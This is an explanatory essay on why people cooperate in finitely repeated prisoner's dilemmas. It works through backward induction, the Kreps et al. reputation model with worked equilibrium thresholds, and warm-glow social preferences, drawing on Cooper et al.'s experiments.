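# Is Reputation the Only Route to Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Games? The Evidence of Cooper et al. (1996) and the Argument of Chan (2000)

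## Why cooperation with a known last round is a puzzle

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Social scientists use it to model situations where individual and joint interests conflict, such as two firms setting prices or two hostile states setting military budgets. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) traces the experiments back to 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two economists play the game and saw more cooperation than theory predicted.

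Firms and states often face the same rival repeatedly, so much of the theory concerns repeated play. Its predictions depend on whether the players know which round is the last. If they do not, selfish players can keep each other cooperating by threatening to stop. With a known last round, the standard argument implies that selfish players will defect from the first round, yet many people in experiments cooperate. Since 1982, the leading explanation has been reputation, meaning roughly that a selfish player cooperates to appear unselfish. Researchers dispute how much of the cooperation this explains and whether anything else contributes.

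### A single round

Cooper et al. (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, gave their subjects the following payoffs, in points. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 800, 800 | 0, 1000 |
| **Row defects** | 1000, 0 | 350, 350 |

The temptation payoff, T, is what a player gets for defecting against a cooperator (1000). R is the reward for mutual cooperation (800), P is the punishment for mutual defection (350), and S is the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector (0). A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

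If the column player cooperates, Row gets 800 points by cooperating and 1000 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets nothing by cooperating and 350 by defecting. Defecting earns Row more in both cases, which makes it a *dominant* action, and Row can work this out without knowing anything about Column. Column is in the same position, so both defect and get 350 each, although they would get 800 each if both cooperated. Taking turns exploiting one another would average only 500 each per round, which is also less than they would get from mutual cooperation.

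All this holds for egoists, players who care only about their own payoff. An experimenter can control the points but not how subjects feel about them. A subject whose dislike of exploiting a cooperator outweighs 200 points would rather cooperate with a cooperator, so the payoff table does not describe the game that subject is playing.

### Counting back from the last round

Suppose two egoists play a match, a series of rounds with the same partner, and both know it will last exactly ten rounds. They see each other's choice after every round and add up their points. Backward induction, which means solving a game from its last round to its first, removes the seemingly natural incentive to cooperate early on in order to encourage the partner to do the same.

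In a ten-round match, nothing follows round 10, so it is a one-shot game, a game between partners who will not meet again, and both players defect whatever has happened before. The only reason to cooperate in round 9 would be to influence the partner's choice in round 10, but the partner will defect then regardless, so both players defect in round 9 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1, and to a match of any length N. If both players will defect in every later round no matter what, the choice in the current round affects only that round's points, and defecting earns more of them. Two egoists who reason like this finish a ten-round match with 3,500 points each, when cooperating throughout would have given them 8,000 each.

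Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, applies the argument to a chain store that faces possible competitors in twenty towns, one after another. The chain has no reason to fight the last entrant, because there are no later ones to scare off. It therefore has no reason to impress the last entrant by fighting the nineteenth, and the same reasoning runs back to the first town. Yet one would expect the chain to fight the first entrant, at a loss, to build a reputation for toughness that scares off the other nineteen. The economist Reinhard Selten published this as the chain-store paradox in 1978.

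Three assumptions carry the argument, and each of them is open to doubt.

The induction starts from the assumption that players are egoists. Suppose instead that both players would rather cooperate in round 10 with a partner who cooperates, though each would still defect on a defector. The last round can then end in mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on what each expects of the other, so there is no fixed outcome from which to reason back to earlier rounds. If only one player has these preferences and both know that the second is an egoist, they know that the egoist will defect in round 10. The best reply is to defect as well, and the induction runs as before.

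The players must also share the knowledge of when the match ends, though a shared upper limit on its length is enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and lives less than a thousand years cannot deal with a given customer more than a trillion times or so. If both know this, they can start the induction at the trillionth sale and conclude that they should cheat each other today. But according to a proof in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds already makes cooperation possible.

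Common knowledge of rationality is the most demanding of the three. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, define it as both players being rational, both knowing this, both knowing that both know it, and so on without end. Defection throughout a ten-round match requires only part of this infinite series. To defect in round 10, I need only be rational myself. To defect in round 9, I must also be sure that my partner is rational, since otherwise my cooperating now might affect what he does next. In round 8, I must also be sure that he is sure that I am rational. Defecting in round 1 requires nine such levels of certainty.

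The assumptions behind backward induction must also hold when players see evidence against them. Suppose both players have cooperated for eight rounds. The argument requires each to be certain that the other will now defect, although the other has never done so. Some philosophers have concluded that the assumptions undermine themselves. They argue that if a player cooperates "irrationally" at the start, her partner has reason to doubt her rationality and may therefore cooperate too, which leaves her better off than if she had defected. Even if that conclusion is too strong, a player who is slightly unsure about the partner may be unable to complete the induction, and the reputation explanation starts from this kind of doubt.

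Cooperation does not return if we replace the step-by-step reasoning with the usual more relaxed notion of rational play, Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies each of which is a best reply to the other. This notion is more relaxed because it allows empty threats. A strategy may include a punishment that the player would not want to carry out, provided the occasion never comes up. Even so, in every Nash equilibrium of the match, both players defect in every round they actually play. To see why, take any pair of strategies under which somebody cooperates at some point, and look at the last round in which this happens. The player who cooperates there could defect instead and immediately gain at least 200 points. The worst the partner can do in return is defect in all the remaining rounds, which both players were going to do anyway, so the pair of strategies is not a Nash equilibrium.

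Defecting is dominant in a single round, but always defecting is not dominant in a ten-round match, because the best strategy depends on what the partner does. Suppose the partner plays *grim*, cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for good. Against grim, a player who always defects gets 1,000 points once and 350 nine times, for a total of 4,150. A player who cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth gets 8,200. So whether to defect from the start depends on what a player believes the partner will do.

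The puzzle also depends on the one-shot prisoner's dilemma having only one equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, point out that a known ending need not rule out good outcomes in games with several one-shot equilibria. Players of such a game can reward good conduct by playing the better equilibrium in the final rounds, which egoists in a prisoner's dilemma cannot do.

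The experiments do not fit the prediction. Kreps and colleagues called the uniqueness of the all-defect outcome "disturbing" given the very large number of experiments in which both players cooperate for at least some of the match and earn more than they would in equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in long matches of fixed length behave much like people in matches of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. Subjects seem to notice the end coming and respond when it is close, but they do not, at least at first, reason back from the last round to the first.

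### When there is no last round

Take away the last round and the induction has nowhere to start. Suppose that after every round there is some fixed probability, δ, that the match goes on. (Economists more often read δ as a *discount factor*, the weight a player gives to the next round's points compared with this round's. The arithmetic is the same.) Suppose also that both players use grim. As long as both cooperate, each expects 800 points now and 800 in every round that follows, which comes to 800/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 1,000 now and 350 in every later round, which comes to 1,000 + 350δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

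δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 200/650, or about 0.31.

The threat is also credible, because once both players are defecting for good, neither can gain by cooperating alone.

The condition is surprisingly weak. Two egoists can cooperate with δ at 0.31, when a match lasts fewer than one and a half rounds on average, but not in a match of exactly a million rounds. Cooperation depends on whether the players still have enough of a future to lose in every round they reach. For the same reason, Rasmusen separates two easily confused kinds of uncertainty about when a match will end. If it will end on some unknown date before a fixed deadline, the remaining time shrinks toward zero and the game behaves like one of known length. If it has a constant chance of ending in each round, the expected remaining time stays the same however long the players have been playing.

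Grim is one way to sustain one outcome, and there are many others. By defecting in every round, a player can secure at least 350 points a round whatever the partner does. The *folk theorem* says that sufficiently patient players can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them an average above that floor. In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof of the basic version, if one player departs from the pattern, the other holds that player down to the floor from then on, so a patient player loses more than the departure gains. Cooperating in every round is one such pattern. Another is to cooperate for three rounds, let Row exploit Column in the fourth, and repeat, which gives Row an average of 850 and Column 600, still above 350. Defecting forever is an equilibrium as well. The theory of infinitely repeated games therefore shows that selfish players can cooperate but gives no reason to expect that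 they will. Rasmusen concludes that it means nothing to say that a particular behavior can arise in equilibrium in such a game, since practically any behavior can.

### What "reputation" means

In ordinary speech, a reputation is a link between what someone has done and what others expect of them. Several quite different mechanisms can produce this link, and writers on cooperation call all of them "reputation".

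One reason to cooperate in a repeated game is fear of a partner's retaliation. Two players who use the grim strategy in an endless match may say they are maintaining a reputation for cooperating, which the first defection would destroy. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, treat this as a way of interpreting an equilibrium and note that it adds nothing to the formal analysis. Neither player learns anything about the other, because each knows from the start that the other is an ordinary egoist. Fear of retaliation depends on having future cooperation to lose, and between known egoists a known last round removes that prospect.

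A reputation can also be a record that follows a player to new partners, like a seller's ratings in an online market. Kuwabara, in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, simulates such markets and studies whether these records strengthen or weaken people's trust in general. A record gives even an egoist a reason to behave well in the last round with one partner, because the next partner will hear about it. Such records cannot explain the cooperation that Cooper and colleagues observed, because they told their subjects nothing about how new partners had played before.

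In the dispute over matches with a known end, reputation means a partner's belief, within a single match, about what *type* of player you are. You may be an egoist, or you may be a conditional cooperator, someone who prefers to cooperate if the other player is likely to cooperate and otherwise to defect. Your partner cannot see which you are. He begins with some probability, perhaps a small one, that you are not an egoist, and revises it as he watches you play. An egoist who cooperates keeps that probability above zero, while one who defects reveals his type. Because the belief carries over from one round to the next, today's choice can affect later rounds even when everybody knows which round is last. Rasmusen distinguishes this from the reputation involved in retaliation, which is for deciding to be good rather than for Nature having chosen the player to be good.

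Real cases often mix these mechanisms. In Mailath and Samuelson's main example, a firm sells to a new customer in each period. Customers use the firm's record to form a belief about its type, that is, whether it always works hard or would cut corners if it could. Retaliation also plays a part in the reputation model, since a partner who finds out that you are an egoist will defect from then on. A laboratory match between two anonymous strangers is useful partly because it removes this kind of record.

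### How strong a claim

"Reputation explains cooperation" can mean at least three things, and evidence that sinks one of them may leave the others untouched.

On the most modest reading, reputation *can* produce cooperation among selfish players who know when their match will end. Kreps and colleagues proved this mathematically in 1982, so no experiment could refute it. They showed that a small doubt of the right kind about the partner is enough to make cooperation rational until near the end.

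A bolder reading is that reputation *does* produce the cooperation that experimenters observe. This is a claim about how people behave, and it can be partly true, since reputation might account for most of the cooperation in a given experiment, some of it, or hardly any. Testing it requires checking the model's predictions about who cooperates, when they stop, and how they respond to a partner's defection. The average rate of cooperation isn't enough, because a model can correctly predict the general decline in cooperation over a match and still be wrong about nearly every individual.

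The strongest reading of the reputation explanation is that nothing else produces cooperation. Kreps and colleagues do not claim this, but it is the easiest version to test. In a one-shot game between strangers, with no record of their choices, an egoist cannot profit later from a good impression, so substantial cooperation there must have another source. Even if the strongest claim fails, reputation could still matter in longer matches. People might bring some kindness to every game and also cooperate for strategic reasons when they expect to meet again.

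Cooper and colleagues compared one-shot games with ten-round matches and concluded that neither reputation nor altruism alone could explain what their subjects did. Chan (2000), in *On the Non-Existence of Reputation Effects in Two-Person Infinitely-Repeated Games*, questioned the power of reputation theory in a different setting. He considered infinitely repeated games between comparably patient players, where a rational player might imitate a commitment type, meaning a player who follows a fixed strategy whatever the payoffs. Chan proved that the rational player may gain nothing from this if the other player thinks such types are rare enough.

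## How a small doubt makes selfish players cooperate

Kreps and colleagues kept the selfish players and the known last round, but dropped the backward-induction argument's assumption that each player is certain what the other is like. They found that a doubt of one in a hundred, or one in a thousand, can keep two selfish players cooperating for nearly all of a match if the match is long enough. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, calls this the first example of a reputation effect. The doubt makes long cooperation an equilibrium and removes the equilibrium in which both players defect from the start, whereas the folk theorem only adds equilibria.

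They look for a *sequential equilibrium*, in which each player at every point does what is best from there on, given his beliefs, and revises those beliefs by the laws of probability as he watches the other play. The model has two versions, which differ in what the doubt is about.

### An opponent who may play tit-for-tat

In the first version, only Column is unsure what type of player the other is. With a small probability, q, Row can only play tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies Column's last action. Otherwise Row is an egoist who can play any strategy. Column is an egoist, and Row knows it.

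Suppose a game with the payoffs from Cooper and colleagues' experiment has 100 rounds left, and Column thinks there is a 1 percent chance that Row is a tit-for-tat player. Column can cooperate until Row first defects, and defect from then on. Compared with the 350 points a round from mutual defection, Column loses at most 350 points in total, which happens if Row defects straight away. If Row does play tit-for-tat, Column gains 450 points in each of the 100 rounds, or 45,000 in all. One percent of 45,000 is 450, which is more than the 350 at risk. Column may have a better strategy, but any equilibrium must give Column at least as much as this strategy does.

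If Row is an egoist and ever makes a move that a tit-for-tat player would not make, Column learns that he is an egoist, and Row knows that Column knows. Backward induction then applies as usual, and both get 350 points a round until the end. Defecting on a cooperating Column therefore gains Row at most 650 points over the mutual-defection payoff, and only once. If he keeps playing tit-for-tat, he earns nearly as much as Column, because a player who copies can fall behind by at most what he loses when exploited in one round. Column earns at least as much as the gamble would give him, and that amount grows with the number of rounds left.

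Row therefore weighs a one-time gain against a loss that grows with the number of rounds remaining. Kreps and colleagues calculate how many rounds must remain to guarantee that the loss is larger. For these payoffs, the number is 6/q + 2. If q is 10 percent, an egoistic Row is certain to imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than 62 rounds remain, and if q is 1 percent, as long as more than 602 remain.

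The length of the match, N, does not appear in the formula. Lengthening a match from 1,000 rounds to 2,000 adds 1,000 rounds at the front, where Row is imitating anyway, and leaves the final stretch unchanged. Column could still defect in the early rounds, but against a partner who copies, Column loses at least 450 points on average for every round of defection, compared with steady cooperation. Column will accept such losses only to gain something in the final stretch. Because that stretch has a fixed length, the number of early defections has a fixed limit too. The theorem is that in every sequential equilibrium, the number of rounds in which either player defects stays below a limit that depends on the payoffs and the prior but not on N. If we also exclude equilibria that both players could improve on by moving to another, nobody defects before the final stretch.

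The limits are loose. In an example from Kreps and colleagues, Column is certain that Row plays tit-for-tat and would defect only in the last round, but their limit allows for defection in the last ten. They do not describe the final stretch exactly, because the equilibria there are very complicated.

Both kinds of Row behave identically during the long cooperative phase, so Column learns nothing about which kind he faces. After several hundred rounds of cooperation, he still puts the probability that Row is a tit-for-tat player at 1 percent. A selfish Row doesn't need to raise that probability, as long as he doesn't reveal that he is selfish.

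Cooperation can arise even when Column knows that Row is an egoist, as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row then plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column pretends to be deceived because he benefits too. Kreps and colleagues carry this one level further, to a Row who knows that Column knows and a Column who is unsure whether Row knows this. Cooperation survives there too, and they argue that the same reasoning can be extended indefinitely. Cooperation is ruled out only when it is common knowledge that Row is an egoist, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

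### An opponent who may like to cooperate

No set of feelings about a single round, added up over the rounds, would lead someone to copy the partner's last action, as a tit-for-tat player does. In their second version, Kreps and colleagues therefore make players unsure only about how the other values a single round. Each player assigns a small probability to the other being a conditional cooperator. In Cooper and colleagues' game, a "warm glow" from cooperating worth between 200 and 350 points would turn an egoist into a conditional cooperator.

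There is then an equilibrium in which egoists on both sides cooperate until the last few rounds. If anyone defects, the other player concludes that the defector is an egoist, and both defect from then on. Kreps and colleagues note that each player must be unsure whether the other is an egoist, because the induction applies again if either is known to be one. More important, in their view, defection throughout is also an equilibrium, so cooperation is not inevitable. This is true even between two conditional cooperators who are certain of each other's tastes, but not in Kreps and colleagues' tit-for-tat version once the match is long enough.

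### Two rounds

Short matches can be solved by hand, so they show how the doubt works. Cooper and colleagues set out the two-round case. Each player starts with a prior probability q that the other will cooperate until their partner defects and will defect after that. A commitment type who plays grim does this by definition. A conditional cooperator does it if their taste for cooperation is strong enough that they still cooperate in the final round, when the partner may well be an egoist about to defect.

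An egoist will certainly defect in round 2, but the best choice in round 1 depends on what kind of player the partner is.

| Partner | Cooperate, then defect | Defect twice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 800 + 1000 | 1000 + 350 | +450 |
| Egoist who cooperates in round 1 | 800 + 350 | 1000 + 350 | −200 |
| Egoist who defects in round 1 | 0 + 350 | 350 + 350 | −350 |

Suppose all egoists cooperate in round 1. Then cooperating is worth it for each of them if 450q ≥ 200(1 − q), which gives

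q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 200/650, or about 0.31.

This is also the lowest chance of another round at which two players using grim can cooperate in a match with no fixed end. The algebra is the same, with doubt about the partner replacing doubt about when the match ends.

If all other egoists instead defect in round 1, cooperating is worthwhile only if 450q ≥ 350(1 − q), that is, if q is at least 350/800, or about 0.44. So above 0.44 an egoist should cooperate in round 1 whatever other egoists do, and below 0.31 no egoist should. Between these values, an egoist's best choice depends on what they expect other egoists to do, and both "all egoists cooperate" and "all egoists defect" are equilibria.

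In that middle range there is also an equilibrium in which egoists *mix*, cooperating with some probability c. An egoist will do so only if cooperating and defecting pay equally well, so c has to satisfy

450q = (1 − q)[200c + 350(1 − c)].

At a prior of 0.40 this gives c = 1/3. Out of 100 partners, 40 are conditional cooperators, who all cooperate, and 60 are egoists, of whom 20 cooperate. So 40 of the 60 who cooperate are conditional cooperators. By Bayes' rule, a player who sees the partner cooperate raises the probability that the partner is a conditional cooperator from 0.40 to 2/3.

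Oddly, the egoists' probability of cooperating in the mixing equilibrium falls from 1 to 0 as the prior rises from 0.31 to 0.44. Each egoist's c must keep the other egoist indifferent, and the more conditional cooperators there are, the lower the c that does this.

### Three rounds

With three rounds, a prior of 7/52 (about 0.135) is enough, which is less than half the smallest prior that works with two rounds.

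Egoists defect in round 3, the last round. If the players cooperate in round 1, they begin round 2 facing the two-round game just solved, with their updated belief about the partner in place of the prior. Egoists can therefore cooperate with certainty in round 2 if that belief has reached 4/13 (about 0.31, as before). The belief starts at 0.135, so it has to more than double in round 1.

Cooperation in round 1 can raise the belief only if some egoists defect in that round. If every egoist cooperated, the belief in round 2 would still be 0.135, and egoists would defect there. If egoists instead cooperate in round 1 with probability 0.35, the chance that a partner cooperates is 0.135 + 0.865 × 0.35, or about 0.438. After seeing cooperation, a player's belief is then 0.135/0.438, or about 4/13, as needed.

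The last step is to check that an egoist is willing to mix in round 1. If both players cooperate in that round, he expects 800 in round 2. In round 3 he gets 1,000 from a conditional cooperator and 350 from an egoist, for an expected payoff of 550. His total for the two rounds is then 1,350, compared with 700 if either player defects in round 1.

- Cooperating in round 1 yields 0.4375 × (800 + 1,350) + 0.5625 × (0 + 700), or 1,334 points.
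- Defecting yields 0.4375 × (1,000 + 700) + 0.5625 × (350 + 700), also 1,334 points.

The two are equal, so it is an equilibrium for egoists to cooperate with probability 0.35 in round 1, for certain in round 2, and never in round 3. But two egoists both cooperate in round 1 only about one time in eight. At this prior it is also an equilibrium for every egoist to defect in all three rounds.

### Longer matches

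Cooper and colleagues give a procedure for any number of rounds. It starts from a belief in the last round and works back, using Bayes' rule, the condition that egoists be indifferent in every round in which they mix, and the value of the rounds still to come. For their payoffs the procedure reduces to a short formula. Write m for the probability that a partner who has cooperated so far cooperates again in a given round. In every round in which egoists mix,

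m = 350/(150 + 650 × m in the following round),

and m equals 1 in the next-to-last round. The prior that this requires is 4/13 multiplied by all the m's of the earlier rounds, since every time the partner cooperates, the belief goes up by a factor of 1/m.

The table shows the results. Its last column gives a separate threshold that Cooper and colleagues also establish, which is how high the prior must be before it stops being an equilibrium for all egoists to defect from round 1. This threshold assumes that conditional cooperators always open with cooperation.

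| Rounds | Prior at which egoists can cooperate | Prior above which they cannot all defect throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.308 | 0.438 |
| 3 | 0.135 | 0.280 |
| 4 | 0.108 | 0.206 |
| 5 | 0.056 | 0.163 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.135 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.080 |

In a ten-round match, egoists can start out cooperating if they think there is a 0.6 percent chance that their opponent is not an egoist. If they think the chance is above 8 percent, some of them must start out cooperating.

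The smallest priors sustain little cooperation, though. The belief that a partner is not an egoist can rise about fiftyfold, from 0.006 to 0.31 by round 9, only because egoists defect along the way. A player who keeps cooperating in this equilibrium has only about a 2 percent chance of having a partner who cooperates in all of the first eight rounds.

A larger prior supports much more cooperation. If the prior is 7/52 and the match has ten rounds, egoists can cooperate for certain in rounds 1 to 7 and play the last three rounds exactly as they would play the three-round game. Defecting in round 7 would gain 200 points immediately but lose about 284 in expected later earnings, and defecting earlier would lose even more. With 100 rounds, they could cooperate for certain in the first 97. This illustrates the tit-for-tat theorem, because cooperation can break down only in the last three rounds,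 however long the match is.

### What an experiment can check

The model makes several predictions about play that an experimenter can observe.

- Egoists defect in one-shot games and in the last round of every match.
- After either player defects, neither cooperates again in that match.
- Cooperation falls as the match goes on, since egoists who drop out do not return.
- Cooperation is more common in longer matches, both because a smaller prior is enough and because more of the rounds come before the final stretch.

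Nobody can see who is an egoist, so the model's prediction for one-shot games depends on how many players really are conditional cooperators. Cooper and colleagues take the model to mean that all players are egoists who mistakenly suspect that some others are not. Cooperation in one-shot games should then be zero. If the suspicion is correct and a few players really are conditional cooperators, the cooperation rate in one-shot games and last rounds can be above zero, but no higher than the share of conditional cooperators. Frequent cooperation in last rounds would mean that conditional cooperators are not rare, whereas the theory was appealing because it needed only a few.

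The prediction that cooperation never resumes holds for grim players and for conditional cooperators as described above. It is weaker in the tit-for-tat version, because a tit-for-tat player forgives. Column can defect for a while, then return to cooperating and lead Row to do the same, and the limit that Kreps and colleagues calculate allows for this. But Row cannot undo a defection in their model, because it proves that he is an egoist.

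The prior determines whether cooperation starts to decline in round 2 or round 8, so the theory can fit either a gradual slide or a sudden late collapse. But the model implies that the decline is strategic. Players understand the game from the beginning and stop cooperating because fewer rounds remain. The model gives them no reason to play their twentieth match differently from their first.

Doubling all the payoffs in round 2 of the two-round game halves the prior at which egoists can cooperate for certain in round 1, from 0.31 to 0.15, because there is twice as much to gain from a cooperative partner later. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, reach a similar conclusion in a more general model. Their players differ in how likely the partner must be to cooperate before they want to cooperate themselves, so some always cooperate, some always defect and many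 are in between. The model predicts more cooperation in round 1 than in round 2, and more cooperation in round 1 as the stakes in round 2 grow relative to those in round 1. It also implies that a pair will earn most when the stakes in round 2 are one and a half to two times those in round 1.

### Why the type has to punish

Not every unselfish type gives egoists a reason to cooperate. Suppose an egoist thinks the partner may be someone who always cooperates. Against such a partner in a two-round match, the egoist gets 2,000 points by defecting twice and 1,800 by cooperating first and then defecting. The partner will cooperate in round 2 either way, so the egoist gains nothing from a good reputation and gives up 200 points to build one. A reputation is equally useless against a partner who always defects. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the altruists in the reputation model must be people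 who answer defection with defection. If the altruists cooperated unconditionally, egoists would defect from the first round, however common the altruists were.

For reputation to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the type that selfish players imitate must base its next action on the partner's last one. In the chain-store game, by contrast, a type that always fights entrants is enough to scare them off, so a chain that would prefer not to fight can gain by imitating it. Andreoni and Samuelson have to restrict their population for a related reason. If too many players cooperate unconditionally, the others have little need to encourage cooperation by cooperating first.

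### Where the types come from

One objection to relying on such particular types is that the theory explains why rational people cooperate by supposing that a few people follow a rule, and the theorist picks the rule. There is some reason to pick tit-for-tat. Kreps and colleagues point out that this simple and natural strategy won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournament of strategies for the game. But if someone plays tit-for-tat because of some compulsion outside the game, the explanation still depends on a little irrationality.

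Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, answer the part of the objection that concerns irrationality. They prove that for every commitment type in any finitely repeated game, one can construct a fully rational "twin" who behaves the same way. The twin can choose any action in any round, and he maximizes the sum of his payoffs over the rounds. The only doubt in their model is about the payoffs of the one-round game that is repeated.

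If we build a twin by changing a player's payoffs for a single round so that one action is always best, the twin always cooperates or always defects, and neither has any effect here. Weinstein and Yildiz instead construct a twin who does not know his own payoffs. He believes that if his partner is an ordinary egoist, he will earn zero whatever either of them does, so his choice depends only on the unlikely case in which his partner belongs to one of many extra types. Some of these types would reward him in the last round for having followed tit-for-tat all along, so he follows it. In the last round he can no longer be rewarded later, but by then he has learned from his partner's behavior which action is best for him.

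The construction needs many extra types, especially in long matches, but their combined probability can be as small as one likes. If there is a 1 percent chance of a tit-for-tat player, the extra types might have a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. An ordinary egoist faces the same situation as in the original model, so the equilibria for egoists are the same. An experimenter who saw only players' actions could hardly tell the two models apart.

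How much this helps depends on how strange one finds the twin, whose reasoning is much more elaborate than simply playing tit-for-tat. Weinstein and Yildiz stress that their proof needs players who do not know their own payoffs, and they leave open how much of it would hold if everyone did. Few people who play tit-for-tat can have reached it by such reasoning. The theorem is better read as showing that reputation models do not logically require irrational players than as explaining why real people cooperate.

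The same article also proves that both players defect in every round if it is common knowledge that everyone's payoffs for a single round are close to those of the prisoner's dilemma. This holds however long the match and however varied the players' beliefs. In Cooper and colleagues' game, "close" means that every true payoff differs from the table by less than 100 points. Defecting then always gives a higher payoff in the current round, so backward induction works as it does between players known to be selfish. A small chance of meeting a partner with very different motives can therefore sustain cooperation, but small differences in everyone's motives cannot.

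Guttman's *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* offers another way to account for the types. It puts rational players into an evolutionary model alongside tit-for-tat players, so that the uncertainty Kreps and colleagues assume arises within the model. The rest of the objection is harder to answer, because the predictions depend heavily on which types people suspect. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a theorist can make almost any outcome an equilibrium of a long match by choosing suitable rare types. Weinstein and Yildiz's twins have the same problem, since every commitment type has a twin, including types nobody would think of.

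## How social preferences produce cooperation without reputation

In the reputation model, egoists cooperate because their partners might think they are kinder than they are. A simpler explanation is that some players really are kinder and value cooperation beyond the points it earns them. Such players could cooperate even in one-shot games. It is harder to say how much of the cooperation in long matches they could account for if every egoist defected.

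### The warm glow

Cooper and colleagues use a simple model of such preferences. A player who cooperates gets a "warm glow" worth d extra points, whatever the partner does, and d varies from person to person. Their subjects played for a chance to win one dollar, and every ten points raised that chance by one percentage point, so a d of 250 is worth about 25 cents.

Against a cooperator, cooperating gives 800 + d and defecting gives 1,000. Against a defector, cooperating gives d and defecting gives 350. Players therefore fall into three kinds, depending on their value of d.

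- An egoist has a d below 200 and defects against anyone.
- A conditional cooperator has a d between 200 and 350, and prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and defect on a defector.
- An unconditional cooperator has a d above 350 and cooperates with anyone. Cooper and colleagues call these players "dominant strategy altruists".

An egoist in this sense need not be heartless. Someone with a d of 190 likes cooperating a good deal and still always defects.

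Conditional cooperators exist in this model only because a player loses more by cooperating with a defector (P − S, or 350) than they gain by defecting on a cooperator (T − R, or 200). If the gain were larger than the loss, players with intermediate preferences would cooperate with defectors and defect on cooperators.

### One round

Suppose a share r of possible partners cooperate. A player who cooperates expects 800r + d, and one who defects expects 1,000r + 350(1 − r), which is 350 + 650r. Cooperating is at least as good if

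d ≥ 350 − 150r.

A player with a d of 250 will therefore cooperate in a one-shot game only if at least two thirds of the others do.

If all the altruists are conditional cooperators, it is always an equilibrium for everyone to defect. Suppose 80 percent of players have a d of 250 and the rest are egoists. Then it is also an equilibrium for all the altruists to cooperate. In a third equilibrium, each altruist cooperates with probability 5/6, so exactly two thirds of all players cooperate. Everyone, including the egoists, does best when all the altruists cooperate, but the game does not guarantee that they will.

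A few unconditional cooperators can lead others to cooperate. If 10 percent of players have a d above 350, anyone with a d of at least 335 does better by cooperating. If that brings in another 10 percent, the threshold falls to 320, which may bring in more. The process stops when the share of players above the threshold equals the share used to calculate it.

### Ten rounds with the same partner

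Now suppose the same people play a ten-round match. Egoists defect throughout, while altruists cooperate in round 1 and keep cooperating only if their partner also cooperated in round 1. Two altruists who meet then recognise each other after one round and cooperate to the end. Should a player with a d of 250 follow the altruists' plan or defect throughout?

- If the partner is an altruist, the plan gives 10 × 1,050, or 10,500 points. Defecting gives 1,000 + 9 × 350, or 4,150. The plan gains 6,350.
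- If the partner is an egoist, the plan gives 250 + 9 × 350, or 3,400 points, and defecting gives 3,500. The plan loses 100.

The plan is worthwhile if 6,350r ≥ 100(1 − r), where r is now the share of altruists, so r must be at least 100/6,450, or about 1.6 percent. The player risks 100 points in both the repeated game and a one-shot game, but repetition raises the possible gain from 50 points (1,050 minus 1,000) to 6,350. Even someone with a d of exactly 200, who would cooperate in a one-shot game only if everyone else did, needs no more than 2.5 percent of players to be altruists.

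Repetition can therefore raise cooperation even if no egoist pretends to be an altruist. Suppose 10 percent of players have a d of 340, another 10 percent have a d of 250, and the rest are egoists. In a one-shot game, the first group can cooperate because they need only 7 percent of others to do so, but the second group will defect. In a two-round match, all the altruists can cooperate in round 1, which raises the cooperation rate from 10 to 20 percent. An experimenter who compared only these two rates might mistakenly attribute the difference to reputation.

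### The point at which egoists join in

Once there are enough altruists, egoists will imitate them. Suppose one egoist pretends to be an altruist in a ten-round match while all other egoists defect.

- If the partner is an altruist, the egoist gets 9 × 800 + 1,000, or 8,200 points, by cooperating until the last round. Defecting throughout gives 4,150. Pretending gains 4,050, which is 450 in each of nine rounds.
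- If the partner is an egoist, pretending loses 350 points in round 1.

Pretending pays if 4,050r > 350(1 − r), which means r must be above 350/4,400, or about 8 percent. For a match of N rounds the limit is

(P − S)/((P − S) + (N − 1)(R − P)).

Above this same threshold, egoists in the reputation model cannot all defect in every round. The table compares it with the share that a player with a d of 250 needs.

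| Rounds | Share of altruists that a player with d = 250 needs | Share above which egoists start to pretend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | never |
| 2 | 11.8% | 43.8% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 16.3% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 3.9% |

Preferences alone can account for behavior in a ten-round match only if the share of altruists, r, is below 8 percent. Cooperation is then below 8 percent in round 1 and at most about 0.6 percent (r × r) afterwards, because only altruists matched with each other continue to cooperate. For half of all players to cooperate in the later rounds, about 71 percent would have to be altruists, and with anywhere near that many, an egoist would do better by pretending to be one.

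In the equilibrium where only altruists cooperate, cooperation drops once, after round 1, and then stays level. There is no endgame effect, because the players still cooperating in round 10 do not want to exploit each other.

There are two ways altruists could exceed the 8 percent limit without egoists imitating them. First, the limit does not apply to unconditional cooperators, because an egoist who can exploit a partner in every round gains nothing by pretending to be an altruist. But these cooperators would have to keep cooperating however badly their partners treated them. Second, the limit assumes that egoists work out what pretending would earn, so it could be exceeded if many don't.

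### Andreoni and Samuelson's test

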